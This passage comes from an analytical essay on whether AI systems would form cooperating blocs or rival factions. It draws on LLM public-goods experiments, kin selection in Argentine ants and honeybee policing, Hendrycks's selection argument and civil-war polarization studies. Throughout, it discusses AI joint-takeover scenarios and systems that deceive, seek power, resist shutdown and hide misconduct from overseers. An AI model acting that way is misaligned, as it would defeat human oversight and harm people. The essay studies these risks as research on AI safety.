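Small groups protect cooperation because some, by chance, contain only cooperative agents, which do well enough that others copy them. If half of all agents are cooperative, about 1 in 16 groups of four will be entirely cooperative. For groups of 64, the chance is practically zero, so selfish agents can almost always exploit cooperative ones. The two studies are compatible because Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six players and enlarged the population around them, while Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups themselves.

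#### Instructions and models

Willis and colleagues also mixed cooperative and selfish instructions within groups running on a single model. This is closer to a difference in goals than pairing models from two companies is. In the game where players pay into a common pot, the three models' cooperative strategies cooperated in 39% to 68% of the situations tested, and their selfish strategies in 8% to 14%. The instructions usually mattered more than the choice of model.

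In groups of up to 256 agents, welfare generally fell as the share of selfish strategies rose, but the turning point depended on the model. Cooperation among the Claude and GPT strategies collapsed once fewer than about 40% of the group had cooperative instructions, because those strategies cooperated only if enough others did. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated more often in the early rounds, so even groups made up only of them did fairly well. A developer's choices can therefore affect how much harm conflicting goals do.

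The simulations also show why the number of models is a poor measure of the number of sides. In groups of 64 harvesting a shared resource, 81% of the population ended up with selfish instructions, and these agents were spread across all three models. They didn't form a bloc with a shared goal, because each competed for the resource on behalf of a different user.

### Playing against a copy

Some decision theorists' argument about similar opponents implies that copies should cooperate more readily once they know they are copies. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether telling models that they are playing against themselves changes how they play.

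In their first two experiments, two players each received 10 points per round for 20 rounds and could pay any of them into a common pot. The pot grew by 60% and the players split it equally, so every point paid in returned 0.8 points to each. A player that cares only about its own points should pay nothing, unless it expects its opponent to match it. If the opponent adds *q* points for every point it pays, paying is worthwhile when

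0.8 × (1 + *q*) > 1

so *q* only has to be above 0.25. A selfish model that saw its copy as even slightly likely to mirror its choices would have a good reason to pay.

The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. The table shows how many more points per round the models contributed when they were told they were playing themselves. In the first experiment, the prompts repeated the rules and the opponent's identity every round and asked for reasoning before each move. The second experiment used reworded prompts without the repetition or the request for reasoning.

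| Model | Both told to help the group: first experiment | Both told to help the group: second experiment | Both told to be selfish: first experiment | Both told to be selfish: second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first experiment, selfish models contributed 2 to 3 points more when told they were playing themselves, which is consistent with the decision theorists' argument. But models told to help the group contributed less, which the argument doesn't explain. In the second experiment, the changes were much smaller, and some were in the opposite direction. The repeated reminders may have caused part of the effect in the first experiment. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 counted seven reminders in its reasoning.

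A third experiment put four real copies of the same model in each game. When told this, Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions to help the group contributed up to 2.5 points more per round, as did selfish Qwen3. Selfish Llama 4 stopped contributing earlier and gave less. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

Recognising a copy therefore changes how these models play, but it doesn't reliably make them cooperate. This agrees with Hao and Ho's finding that a little training can change what a model counts as itself. The same unreliability would also make it harder for copies to join forces against people just because they recognise one another. Both conclusions concern models from 2025, and systems that reason more carefully about their copies could behave differently.

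### Habits that depend on the wording

A model's cooperation in these games may have little to do with any goal. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", presented the game as a neutral task, and used an equivalent set of payoffs. The three larger models, which had cooperated in every round, then cooperated between 36% and 52% of the time, while the small model's rate rose from 2% to 72%. In six new games with the same kind of dilemma, random payoffs and neutral labels, the larger models cooperated at most 39% of the time.

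The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the small model that they could set to different strengths, which moved the model's probability of cooperating from 0% to about 93%. The mixed pairs in which one defector ended all cooperation had played the version with the original words, so the vocabulary may partly explain that result.

Results were similar in the game with the shared target. When the risk of disaster was zero, paying into the pool could only waste a player's money, yet four of the five models paid about as much as usual. The researchers then made the wording more neutral and told each player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. Claude's average payment fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4, but Grok's barely changed. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy would earn more at each level of risk, but they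 still paid about the same amount in the game.

Models may also recognise famous games from their training text and repeat what people have written about them. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tried to reduce this problem by not telling agents how their actions would affect their payoffs. The agents harvested a renewable resource and could give up some of their own payoff to punish others, learn from more successful agents and vote on rules. Models still differed in how well they sustained cooperation, so such differences do not appear only in famous games with stated payoffs.

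Even the better-designed games had almost no stakes. No agent could use its winnings to gain power over the others after the game, and most agents could not make binding commitments or arm themselves. A system with a lasting goal could cooperate in every round, because losing a few points would do it no harm and good behaviour might lead people to trust it. Conversely, a model that defects out of habit in a game may have no goal of harming anyone.

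## What kin selection says about similarity and conflict

Experiments in which language models play games are weak evidence about systems with goals of their own. Animals behave as if they had goals, and they share those goals to widely varying degrees. Worker bees die defending a hive in which they rarely breed, while neighbouring colonies of one ant species kill each other in huge numbers. Biologists explain much of this by kin selection, in which natural selection can favour helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. Copies of an AI system are identical, so the theory may seem to predict peace among them.

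### Hamilton's rule

W. D. Hamilton set out the main result in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help another spreads if

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them.

| Who gets the help | *r* | Offspring the recipient must gain for each one the helper gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A clone | 1 | more than 1 |
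| A bee's sister with the same father | 0.75 | more than 1.33 |
| A full sibling in most animals | 0.5 | more than 2 |
| An average fellow worker in a honeybee hive | 0.3 | more than 3.33 |
| A stranger | 0 | no gain is enough |

Unlike most male animals, a male bee has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter. Two sisters with the same father therefore share all the genes they got from him and, on average, half of those they got from their mother, so their relatedness *r* is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so two workers have the same father only about one time in ten, and the average *r* between workers falls to about 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.

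Relatedness is not the share of DNA that two animals have in common, which is very high for any two members of a species. It measures how much likelier than average the recipient is to carry the helper's gene:

*r* = (*q* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of the population that carries the gene and *q* is the chance that the recipient does. If 20% of the population carries it, a carrier's full sibling has a 60% chance of carrying it too, so *r* is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. A random member of the population has a 20% chance, so *r* is 0. If the recipient's chance is only 10%, *r* is about −0.13, and a gene for harming that animal can spread even at some cost to its carrier. The spiteful factions in the arms model had a negative *r* of this kind.

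If 60% of the population carries the gene, a recipient with a 60% chance of carrying it is no more likely to have it than a random member of the population, so *r* is 0 again. Very similar animals can therefore have zero relatedness if they are just as similar to everyone they compete with.

### The Argentine ant

The Argentine ant comes from South America, where colonies fight their neighbours and live alongside many other kinds of ants. Trade carried it to other continents, and it reached California about a century ago. *Success of Introduced Argentine Ants Tied to Reduced Genetic Variation* (McDonald, 2000) describes a single "supercolony" in California that stretches from San Diego to Ukiah, north of San Francisco. Its workers do not fight one another, and the species has displaced native ants along much of the coast.

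*Reduced genetic variation and the success of an invasive species* (Tsutsui, Suarez and colleagues, 2000) traces this peace to a genetic bottleneck, the loss of genetic variety that occurs when a few founders start a population. Ants tell nestmates from outsiders by chemical cues on their bodies, which are partly inherited. If all the founders' descendants have much the same cues, an ant from a distant nest smells like a nestmate. The colonies then stop losing workers in border wars and can outnumber other species.

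The ants live in peace within a supercolony but fight where it borders another. *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin* (Seethaler, 2006) describes a team's study of the five supercolonies known in southern California. The largest borders three of the others. Melissa Thomas collected dead workers every week along short stretches of the border and estimated that fighting around one small supercolony had killed at least 15 million ants in six months.

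Where Argentine ants live in many small, hostile colonies, other species survive, and where they form a few huge supercolonies, other species lose out. This looks like the trade-off between joint takeover and war, if each supercolony stands for a bloc of AIs with shared goals and the native ants stand for people. The border wars in southern California have not made the ants harmless there, which suggests that war among a few large blocs may protect outsiders very little. But the comparison is flawed because ants that arrive on a new continent also leave behind the parasites and competitors that held them back at home, which may help explain their success.

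#### A rival explanation

In 2000, Giraud, Pedersen and Keller collected ants from 33 places along 6,000 km of southern European coast and put pairs of workers from different places together for ten minutes. In 98% of the trials the ants either fought hard or showed no hostility. The researchers concluded in *Evolution of supercolonies* (2002) that Europe had two supercolonies. When workers from different supercolonies met, at least one died in 235 of 241 trials. Workers from the same supercolony never fought, even when their nests were thousands of kilometres apart. After 18 months in the laboratory, when every worker had hatched there, workers from the two supercolonies still fought to the death.

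Giraud and colleagues doubted that a bottleneck had caused this, because the European ants had lost only 28% of their genetic variants and at least six to 13 mated queens must have founded the population. They proposed "genetic cleansing" instead. In a new habitat without natural enemies, nests become crowded and neighbouring colonies fight more often. A colony with common recognition cues meets fewer ants that it takes for enemies, so it fights less and grows faster, and the rare cues disappear.

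The two explanations differ about what kind of similarity brings peace. Within the larger European supercolony, ants from different places differed considerably in their other genes, but how they treated each other depended only on the cues and had no connection with these differences. *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant*, a study of ants in South Africa's Western Cape, likewise found the fiercest fighting where the chemical profiles differed markedly.

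#### What later studies changed

*The diminutive supercolony* compared ants in California with ants in the southeastern United States, and its results fit the bottleneck account. At the same seven places in the genome, the Californian ants had 23 variants and the southeastern ants had 47. Colonies never fought each other in California but fought a great deal in the southeast.

However, both explanations assume that the ants lived in small family colonies before they left South America. Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006), in *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant*, studied four native and six introduced populations and found that the native ants also formed supercolonies, with many queens and effectively unrelated nestmates. These native supercolonies were between 25 and 500 metres across, and some lay only 13 metres from a hostile neighbour. The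 team called the earlier explanations misconceived because they tried to explain a change in social life that had not happened, when only the size of the supercolonies had changed.

Garden ants also probably evolved supercolonies in their native range long before people carried them abroad, according to *The Evolution of Invasiveness in Garden Ants*. People may also give similarity too much credit for the invaders' success. *Intraspecific differences in the invasion success of the Argentine ant Linepithema humile* (Seko, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) linked the spread in Japan of the most successful supercolony to the breadth of its diet. The title finding of *Genetic diversity is positively associated with fine-scale momentary abundance*, a study of an invasive ant, points the other way, with more ants where genetic diversity was higher.

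The finding that ants live in peace within a supercolony and fight other supercolonies still holds. The claim that a loss of diversity created the peace is weaker, because the native ants already lived peacefully within a few hundred metres. A new continent without rivals allowed the same kind of group to grow a thousand times larger.

### Relatives as competitors

The bloc's size also determines whether kin selection can hold it together. Help does a gene little good if the recipient's extra offspring crowd out other carriers of the same gene. In Hamilton's rule, let a helper give up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more. Since 0.5 × 3 is more than 1, the gene for helping spreads. But if the territory is already full, the two additional offspring displace two others. Let *a* be the share of the displaced young that belong to other, equally close relatives of the helper.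 Helping then pays only if

*r* × *b* − *c* − *a* × *r* × (*b* − *c*) > 0

In the example the left side is 0.5 − *a*, so selection stops favoring help once half of the displaced young are the helper's own relatives. For clones, with *r* at 1, the left side is (1 − *a*) × (*b* − *c*), so clones that compete only with one another gain nothing by helping.

Biologists therefore measure relatedness at the scale at which animals compete, and Argentine ants show how much that scale matters. An ant deep inside a supercolony thousands of kilometres wide competes almost entirely with other members of the supercolony, who are as closely related to it as its nestmates are. By that measure its relatedness to its nestmates is 0, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that kin selection does little to maintain the introduced supercolonies. A native supercolony a hundred metres across competes with the one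 next door, so kin selection may help maintain it. The introduced supercolonies, the largest peaceful blocs of animals known, seem to persist because their members inherited a habit of attacking whatever smells foreign and nothing nearby smells foreign to them.

### Policing in place of relatedness

Honeybees cooperate far more than their relatedness can explain. A worker cannot mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers would do this if nobody stopped them. Let *e* workers lay eggs and *w* workers work. A worker who starts laying has a 1 in *e* chance of replacing an average male of the colony, whom she values at *r*, with a son, whom she values at 1. She gains (1 − *r*) ÷ *e*. The colony loses one of its *w* workers and raises correspondingly fewer queens and males,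 both of which she values at *r*, so she loses 2*r* ÷ *w*. The gain and the loss are equal when the share of workers that lay eggs is

(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 + *r*)

| Males the queen mates with | Relatedness among workers | Share of workers expected to lay eggs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10, as in honeybees | 0.3 | 54% |

The formula gives 0% for clones and 100% for strangers. In honeybee colonies that have lost their queen, about 40% of workers lay eggs, not far below the prediction. In colonies with a queen, only 0.01% to 0.1% do. Relatedness can't account for a gap that large. When there is a queen, workers find and eat the eggs that other workers lay, so a worker that lays has hardly any sons. Without a queen, workers stop eating each other's eggs, and the colony raises a last batch of males before it dies out. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) show in a model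 that this policing can explain why so few workers lay eggs when there is a queen.

Comparisons between species support the idea. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared ten species of wasps and bees and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates killed more of those eggs. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related. In colonies without a queen, where nobody polices, fewer workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

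Low relatedness can itself give workers a reason to police each other. If the queen has mated with many males, most workers are half-sisters, and each is more closely related to the queen's sons, who are her brothers, than to other workers' sons. So eating other workers' eggs helps her own genes. Across 90 species of ants, bees and wasps, workers' sons made up 0.14% of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. But workers also police each other in some species whose queens mate only once, and relatedness leaves much of the variation unexplained.

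Policing can also work among unrelated animals. Reef fish let small cleaner fish eat their parasites, and they chase a cleaner that bites healthy tissue. The cleaner behaves better afterwards. But policing also favors animals that evade it. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that policing workers leave alone, perhaps because the eggs smell like a queen's, and bumblebee workers sometimes kill their queen to stop her from eating their eggs.

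So different goals need not lead AI factions to grab constantly if someone can detect the grabbing and take away the gain. It also matters who does the policing. When worker bees police each other, fewer workers waste effort competing to breed, and more work for the colony. Factions that policed one another could likewise become better at competing with everyone else, including people. If people did the policing, they could hold back both grabbing and plotting, but they would have to be able to see both.

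### Cancer

Conflict can arise even among clones. All the cells in a human body descend from one fertilised egg, so their relatedness is close to 1, and most of them give up the chance to leave descendants outside the body. Cancer begins when mutations make one cell and its descendants multiply at the expense of the rest. The mutant cells still share almost all their DNA with their neighbours, but no longer share the genes that controlled their growth.

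The body relies on policing as well as relatedness. Many damaged cells destroy themselves, and immune cells kill some of those that don't. Animals also start each generation from a single cell, so a tumour normally dies with the body it grew in.

Supercolonies are vulnerable in the same way. Pedersen and colleagues describe how a selfish trait, such as inducing larvae to become queens instead of workers, could spread through a supercolony until it collapses. Among small native supercolonies, a healthier neighbour would then take over the territory. A supercolony that covers a whole coast has few neighbours to replace it, so the team expects the largest ones to be unstable over evolutionary time. They would still have displaced other species before collapsing.

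A goal-bloc of AI copies could break up in much the same way if the copies keep learning after release, since Hao and Ho found that a little training can change what a model counts as itself. But copies, like animals, start from a single source, in their case the weight file the developers approved. Whatever a copy learns during its work is lost when the run ends, unless stored memories or further training pass it on.

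### From genes to goals

Hamilton's rule explains how natural selection produced animals that behave as if they valued copies of their genes. No such process has made AI systems value copies of their weights, so the rule does not apply directly to them. In the contest model, *r* is the weight that a faction's goal gives to another faction's gains, and shared code does not determine it. Two identical copies that compete for one server have an *r* of 0, while two systems with the same goal have an *r* of 1 even if they come from rival companies. The experiments in which models faced copies of themselves are consistent with this, since recognising a copy did not reliably make them more cooperative.

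Training an AI model is more like breeding dogs or wheat than like natural selection. Breeders choose the traits they want, and developers choose what to reward, while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights step by step so that it scores better. Developers' choices can still go wrong, because they reward what they can measure, but a trait does not spread merely because it helps its owner reproduce.

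#### Selection after training

Selection can begin once companies decide which AI systems to copy, license, imitate or retire. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argues that this is enough for evolution to shape AI, because systems vary, later ones inherit traits from earlier ones, and some spread more than others. He expects competition between companies and between armed forces to determine which ones spread.

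Hendrycks gives the example of one company that tells its AI agents never to break the law and another that tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents have all the options of the first's and a few more, so they will do slightly better on average. Rivals copy them or lose business. After enough rounds of this competition, the most influential systems are those that deceive, seek power and resist being switched off, even if nobody intended it. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could last minutes, so millions could pass within a human lifetime. Some developers may build AI systems that care about people, but he expects less caring ones to outcompete them.

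Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean disregard for people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, uses the word for any trait that expands AI influence at human expense. Its examples include an AI that helps people build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well. A system can be selfish in this sense and still cooperate fully with other AI systems. Hendrycks's argument therefore gives a reason to expect misaligned systems, but it does not settle whether they would fight one another or act together.

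Kin selection suggests that whether copies of a model cooperate depends partly on what people copy. If a company compares whole fleets, each made up of copies of one model, and keeps the better fleet, it favours models whose copies help one another, because the competition is between fleets. If it instead runs a thousand copies of one model against each other and passes on only the top scorer's memories, all the competition is among copies, so it favours whatever helps one copy beat the rest, including sabotage. The first practice would tend to produce the kind of bloc that could attempt a joint takeover, and the second would tend to produce rivals that share identical code. Hendrycks cites ants as a case in which evolution produced cooperation, but argues that AI development is different. The contrast is reasonable for relations between AI systems and people, since ants cooperate with their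 own colony and not with the species they displace. But a company that selects whole fleets comes close to reproducing the conditions of an ant colony.

#### How much people still choose

One reply to Hendrycks is that, unlike in nature, people can refuse to copy a system they distrust. Customers who dislike agents that break the law will buy others, and a company can return to an earlier version if a new one misbehaves. If customers prefer safe systems, selection favours those systems. Breeders similarly made dogs friendlier than wolves, although friendliness would not have helped a wolf in the wild.

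Hendrycks replies that competition weakens this control. Buyers who insist on checking everything fall behind those who don't, and years without an accident persuade people that they no longer need to check. Buyers can also select only for the behavior they see, so a system that hides its misconduct does as well as one that behaves well. He thinks people can counter these pressures with carefully designed motivations, limits on what systems may do, and institutions that encourage cooperation. Such institutions resemble the policing in a beehive. *Collective Action Problems*, a summary page from an AI safety textbook, is more cautious and presents applying natural selection outside biology as an approach that may be useful.

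The strength of the effect is an empirical question. In the simulation by Huynh and colleagues, copying whichever model earned more did not always favour the selfish models.

Selection also requires differences among systems. If almost every system is a copy of one model, as Hubinger expected, there is little variation for competition to act on, and the population stays as good or as bad as the original. Hendrycks's own optimistic story has this form, with one careful company whose AI dominates the market, and he considers it highly improbable. A mixed population has far more variation. It may include a faction that cares about people, which Zenil and colleagues count on, but that faction has to keep winning customers and computing power against less scrupulous rivals. If Hendrycks is right about the direction of competition, the factions that care about people would shrink, and the population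 would become less safe even if every faction kept its original goals.

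## How many factions, and of what size: evidence from civil wars

A mixed population of AI systems could contain two equal factions, one large faction and a few small ones, or dozens of small ones. AI factions have never fought a war, so there is no direct evidence about which mixture is most dangerous. But the ethnic and religious groups within countries vary in much the same way, and researchers have compared more than a hundred countries to find out which mixtures are associated with civil war.

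### Two measures of division

Fractionalization (F) is the chance that two randomly drawn members of a population belong to different groups. If *s* is each group's share of the population,

F = 1 − Σ*s*²

Each *s*² is the chance that both members come from that particular group. If one group has 80% of the population and another has 20%, these chances add up to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so F is 0.32.

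Polarization (RQ) measures how close a population is to two equal, opposed halves. The economist Marta Reynal-Querol proposed the index in 2002:

RQ = 4Σ*s*²(1 − *s*)

If you draw three people at random, the chance that the first two belong to a particular group with population share *s* and the third does not is *s*²(1 − *s*). RQ adds these chances across all groups and multiplies the sum by 4, so that the index runs from 0 to 1. It is therefore high when people are likely to have both allies and opponents around them. For groups of 80% and 20%, RQ is 4 × (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.64.

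| Population | F | RQ |
|---|---|---|
| One bloc | 0 | 0 |
| Two blocs, 80% and 20% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Two blocs, 60% and 40% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Two equal blocs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One bloc of 60% and four of 10% | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Three equal blocs | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Ten equal blocs | 0.90 | 0.36 |

With only two blocs, RQ is always twice F. With more, the two measures can move in opposite directions. Splitting a bloc always raises F, but splitting one of two equal blocs into small pieces lowers RQ.

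Real countries show the same contrast. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2005), in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, describe Guatemala as 55% Ladino, 42% Maya and 3% other groups, which gives an F of 0.52 and an RQ of 0.96. India, which has many groups, has an F of 0.90 but an RQ of only 0.35.

### Why two large groups may be the worst case

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray make the argument for measuring polarization. They reason that conflict needs groups whose members are similar, so that they stand by one another, and groups that differ from each other, so that they have something to fight about. The groups also have to be large, because a handful of people may be unable to do much even if they bitterly resent everyone else.

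Esteban and Ray's 1994 index, designed for incomes, multiplies the shares of every pair of groups by the distance between them. This would be the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, except that they raise one of the shares to a power greater than 1, which gives large groups extra weight. RQ uses a power of 2 and treats all groups as equally far apart. Reynal-Querol and Montalvo (2004), in *Discrete polarization and the measurement of potential ethnic conflict*, show that when distances are equal, no other power gives an index with the basic properties of polarization.

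The political scientist Donald Horowitz had reached a similar view in 1985. He expected the worst violence where a large minority faces a majority, and less in countries that are very uniform or very diverse. In a very diverse country, small groups need coalition partners to have any influence, and they can change partners. A majority that votes together wins every election, so a large minority has little hope of gaining power through politics.

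The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler suggested that people can cooperate in a rebellion most easily when one group is identified with the government and a second, similar in size, with the rebels. Rebels drawn from many groups would find it harder to stay united. On this view, a very diverse country could be even safer than a uniform one. The argument also bears on joint takeover, because AI plotters, like rebels, have to act together against whoever is in charge.

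### What the civil war data show

Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, found little sign that diversity affects whether a civil war starts. They counted 127 civil wars that each killed at least 1,000 people, in 161 countries between 1945 and 1999, and used a logit regression to estimate what made a war more likely to start in a given year. In this kind of regression, raising a factor by 1 while the others stay the same multiplies the odds of a war starting by *e*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *b* is the factor's coefficient.

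Fearon and Laitin's coefficient for ethnic fractionalization was 0.17, which means that going from a perfectly uniform country to one in which everybody belongs to a different group would multiply the odds of war by only about 1.2. But the margin of error runs from about 0.6 to 2.5, so diversity could also lower the odds somewhat or more than double them. Diverse countries did have more civil wars, but they were also poorer, and the connection disappeared once Fearon and Laitin took income into account. Their main analysis leaves out 13 wars against colonial empires. Adding these raised the coefficient to 0.49, which could still be chance.

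They also tested Horowitz's idea and found that countries with an ethnic majority and a minority of at least 8% were no more likely than others to have a civil war. The test is crude, though, because it puts a country split 91 to 9, with an RQ of 0.33, in the same group as one split almost evenly.

Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, studied wars between 1960 and 1999 and found that the political and social conditions most obviously connected with grievances explained little, while economic conditions explained considerably more. Collier had also suggested that one dominant group might victimise the rest. He counted a group as dominant if it made up 45% to 90% of the population, because the statistical effect was largest and clearest in that range. This choice makes the evidence look stronger than it is, and Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found no reliable effect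 of dominance in their data.

Fearon and Laitin could not reproduce Collier and Hoeffler's earlier result, in which ethnic and religious diversity together lowered the risk of war. They suspect that missing data were partly responsible. Poor countries at war often publish no economic statistics, and the earlier analysis left out about 34 of the 79 wars in its sample for lack of data.

#### Replacing fractionalization with polarization

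Montalvo and Reynal-Querol argued that researchers had been using the wrong measure. They used data on 138 countries, in five-year periods from 1960 to 1999, to estimate what made a country more likely to have a civil war under way. With F and RQ in the same regression, the coefficient for F was 0.17, which could easily be due to chance, and the coefficient for RQ was 2.28, which probably was not. Raising RQ from the average of 0.51 to Guinea's 0.84 almost doubled the probability of war.

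An earlier version of their paper reported that nine of the ten most polarized countries had a civil war between 1960 and 1995, compared with four of the ten most fractionalized.

The results for religion were weaker, but one pair of countries illustrates the argument about organising. Sri Lanka and South Korea have the same religious polarization (0.72), but South Korea's fractionalization is much higher (0.79 compared with 0.49). Sri Lanka had a civil war in this period and South Korea did not. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison proves little.

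*Ethnicity and Conflict* (Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, 2012) extended the period to 2008 and included smaller conflicts, with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year. It also measured how different the groups are, using the family tree of languages. Spanish and Catalan share seven of a possible 15 branches, so the paper's formula puts them only about 0.04 apart, while Spanish and Basque share none and are 1 apart. With this measure, polarization and fractionalization were both associated with more conflict.

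| Study | Countries and years | What it explains | Coefficient for F | Coefficient for polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon and Laitin | 161, 1945–1999 | Whether a civil war starts in a given year | 0.17 (may be chance) | No index |
| Montalvo and Reynal-Querol | 138, 1960–1999 | Whether there is a civil war in a five-year period | 0.17 (may be chance) | 2.28 |
| Esteban and colleagues | 138, 1960–2008 | Whether there is a conflict, large or small, in a five-year period | 1.30 | 7.39 (about 1.85 on RQ's scale) |

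### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they explain different outcomes. Fearon and Laitin look at the start of wars, while Montalvo and Reynal-Querol look at whether a war is going on. If polarization made wars longer but not more frequent, only the second approach would detect an effect, and critics have challenged the polarization result on this ground. Esteban and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis for the start of conflicts, using three definitions of when a new conflict starts. Polarization remained a strong predictor under all three, but fractionalization became a weaker one, and under two of the definitions its effect could have been due to chance.

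The results also depend on how researchers define the groups. Esteban and colleagues' main list divides Mexico into four ethnic groups, while Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists 291 living languages there. Polarization computed without distances, as in RQ, predicted conflict well with the ethnic list and not at all with the language list. The version with distances predicted conflict with both. If every small difference counts as a full division, the index no longer identifies the divisions people fight over.

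Anyone counting AI goal-blocs would face the same choice. They could count developers, models, versions of a model or separately fine-tuned copies, and each count would give a different F and RQ. Suppose there are four equal blocs in two pairs, with a distance of 0.1 within each pair and 1 between pairs. Polarization is about 0.53 on the index that includes distances, scaled to match RQ. If the members of each pair are close enough to act as one side, there are only two blocs and polarization is 1.00. Whether similar blocs would side with each other therefore matters as much as the number of blocs.

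Finally, the effects of the two measures are hard to separate in a sample of this size. When Montalvo and Reynal-Querol left out sub-Saharan Africa and kept F in the regression, the coefficient for RQ fell only from 2.28 to 1.98, but it was no longer statistically significant. They attribute the loss of significance to the extra uncertainty that F adds.

### Shared and divided prizes

Esteban and colleagues explain why both measures can matter. Their theory distinguishes two kinds of prize. The winning group's members split a divided prize, such as oil revenue, among themselves. They all enjoy a shared prize in full, as when their religion becomes dominant or their party controls the state. This distinction is separate from whether rival groups could split the prize to avoid a war.

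In a country of 100 people, if a group of 50 wins oil worth 100, each member gets 2, and if a group of 10 wins it, each gets 10. The oil is worth 100 to either group, so both have the same reason to fight for it. But if the prize is a law that each member of the winning group values at 1, it is worth 50 to the larger group and only 10 to the smaller one. Small groups therefore have less reason to fight over prizes like the law, which are worth the same to each member however large the group is.

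In a large population, the theory gives the approximate intensity of conflict as

cohesion × [λ × P + (1 − λ) × F]

Intensity is the cost of the resources spent on conflict relative to what is at stake, and λ is the part of the prize that is shared. P is polarization that takes into account the distances between groups, and it equals RQ ÷ 4 if those distances are all equal. Cohesion is the weight that members give to the interests of the rest of their group. If it is 0, everyone leaves the fighting to others, and in a large population conflict almost disappears. The next table assumes a cohesion of 1 and equal distances.

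| Groups | Wholly shared prize | Half shared, half divided | Wholly divided prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Two equal | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Three equal | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Ten equal | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Two equal groups are the worst case only if nearly all of the prize is shared. Three equal groups fight harder than two when less than about 86% of the prize is shared, and ten fight harder than two when less than about 71% is shared.

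Esteban and colleagues tested the theory by estimating λ for each country. They treated oil reserves per person as a sign of a divided prize, and dictatorial government as a sign of a shared one, because whoever controls a dictatorship can impose more on everyone else. As the theory predicts, polarization was associated with conflict mainly where the prize was largely shared, and fractionalization mainly where it was largely divided. Once the regression included these interactions with λ, neither polarization nor fractionalization had a reliable effect by itself. The pattern also held when they added a survey-based estimate of cohesion, which they had for only 53 countries.

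The results also suggest that the groups were very cohesive, with members weighing the group's interests about as much as their own or even more. The paper notes that this is likely because a conflict appears in the data only if some group has already persuaded enough of its members to take part.

### Which kind of prize AI factions would fight over

Some things AI factions might want, such as computing power, electricity and money, resemble oil. Others, such as the right to decide what goals the next generation of systems will have or which systems may improve themselves, are more like control of the state. If AI factions behaved like ethnic groups, a fight over these rights would be most intense between two large factions, while a fight over computing power would be more intense among many factions.

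This prediction changes, however, when the factions are goal-blocs rather than ethnic groups. A law is worth less to a small ethnic group because fewer people benefit from it, but a goal-bloc has one goal to satisfy, no matter how many copies it runs. A bloc of ten copies that wants to choose the goals of future systems may value that power as much as a bloc of a thousand copies does. In the example of the 100 people, the law would then be worth the same to every group, just as the oil is.

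In this extension, which isn't part of the published theory, both kinds of prize behave like the divided prize in the table when the factions are goal-blocs, and F is the relevant measure. Conflict would use up half of what is at stake with two equal blocs and 90% with ten. In the guns-or-butter model, two and ten equal factions spend these same shares of their resources on arms. The table assumes full cohesion, which suits copies that share a goal.

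The extension assumes that a small bloc's chance of winning grows in proportion to its effort. If a small lead decides the contest instead, all but the two strongest blocs may drop out. Polarization also becomes relevant again if blocs work for people and each adds up the interests of everyone it serves, because a bloc with few clients then has less at stake in a shared prize than one with many.

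The civil war studies therefore don't settle whether two AI factions are more dangerous than ten. They give a reason to be wary of two large factions, which can organise most easily and, by most of these estimates, are associated with more war among people. The theory suggests that many small AI factions might not be much safer, since the main reason small human groups hold back from shared prizes may not apply to them.

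### How far the comparison holds

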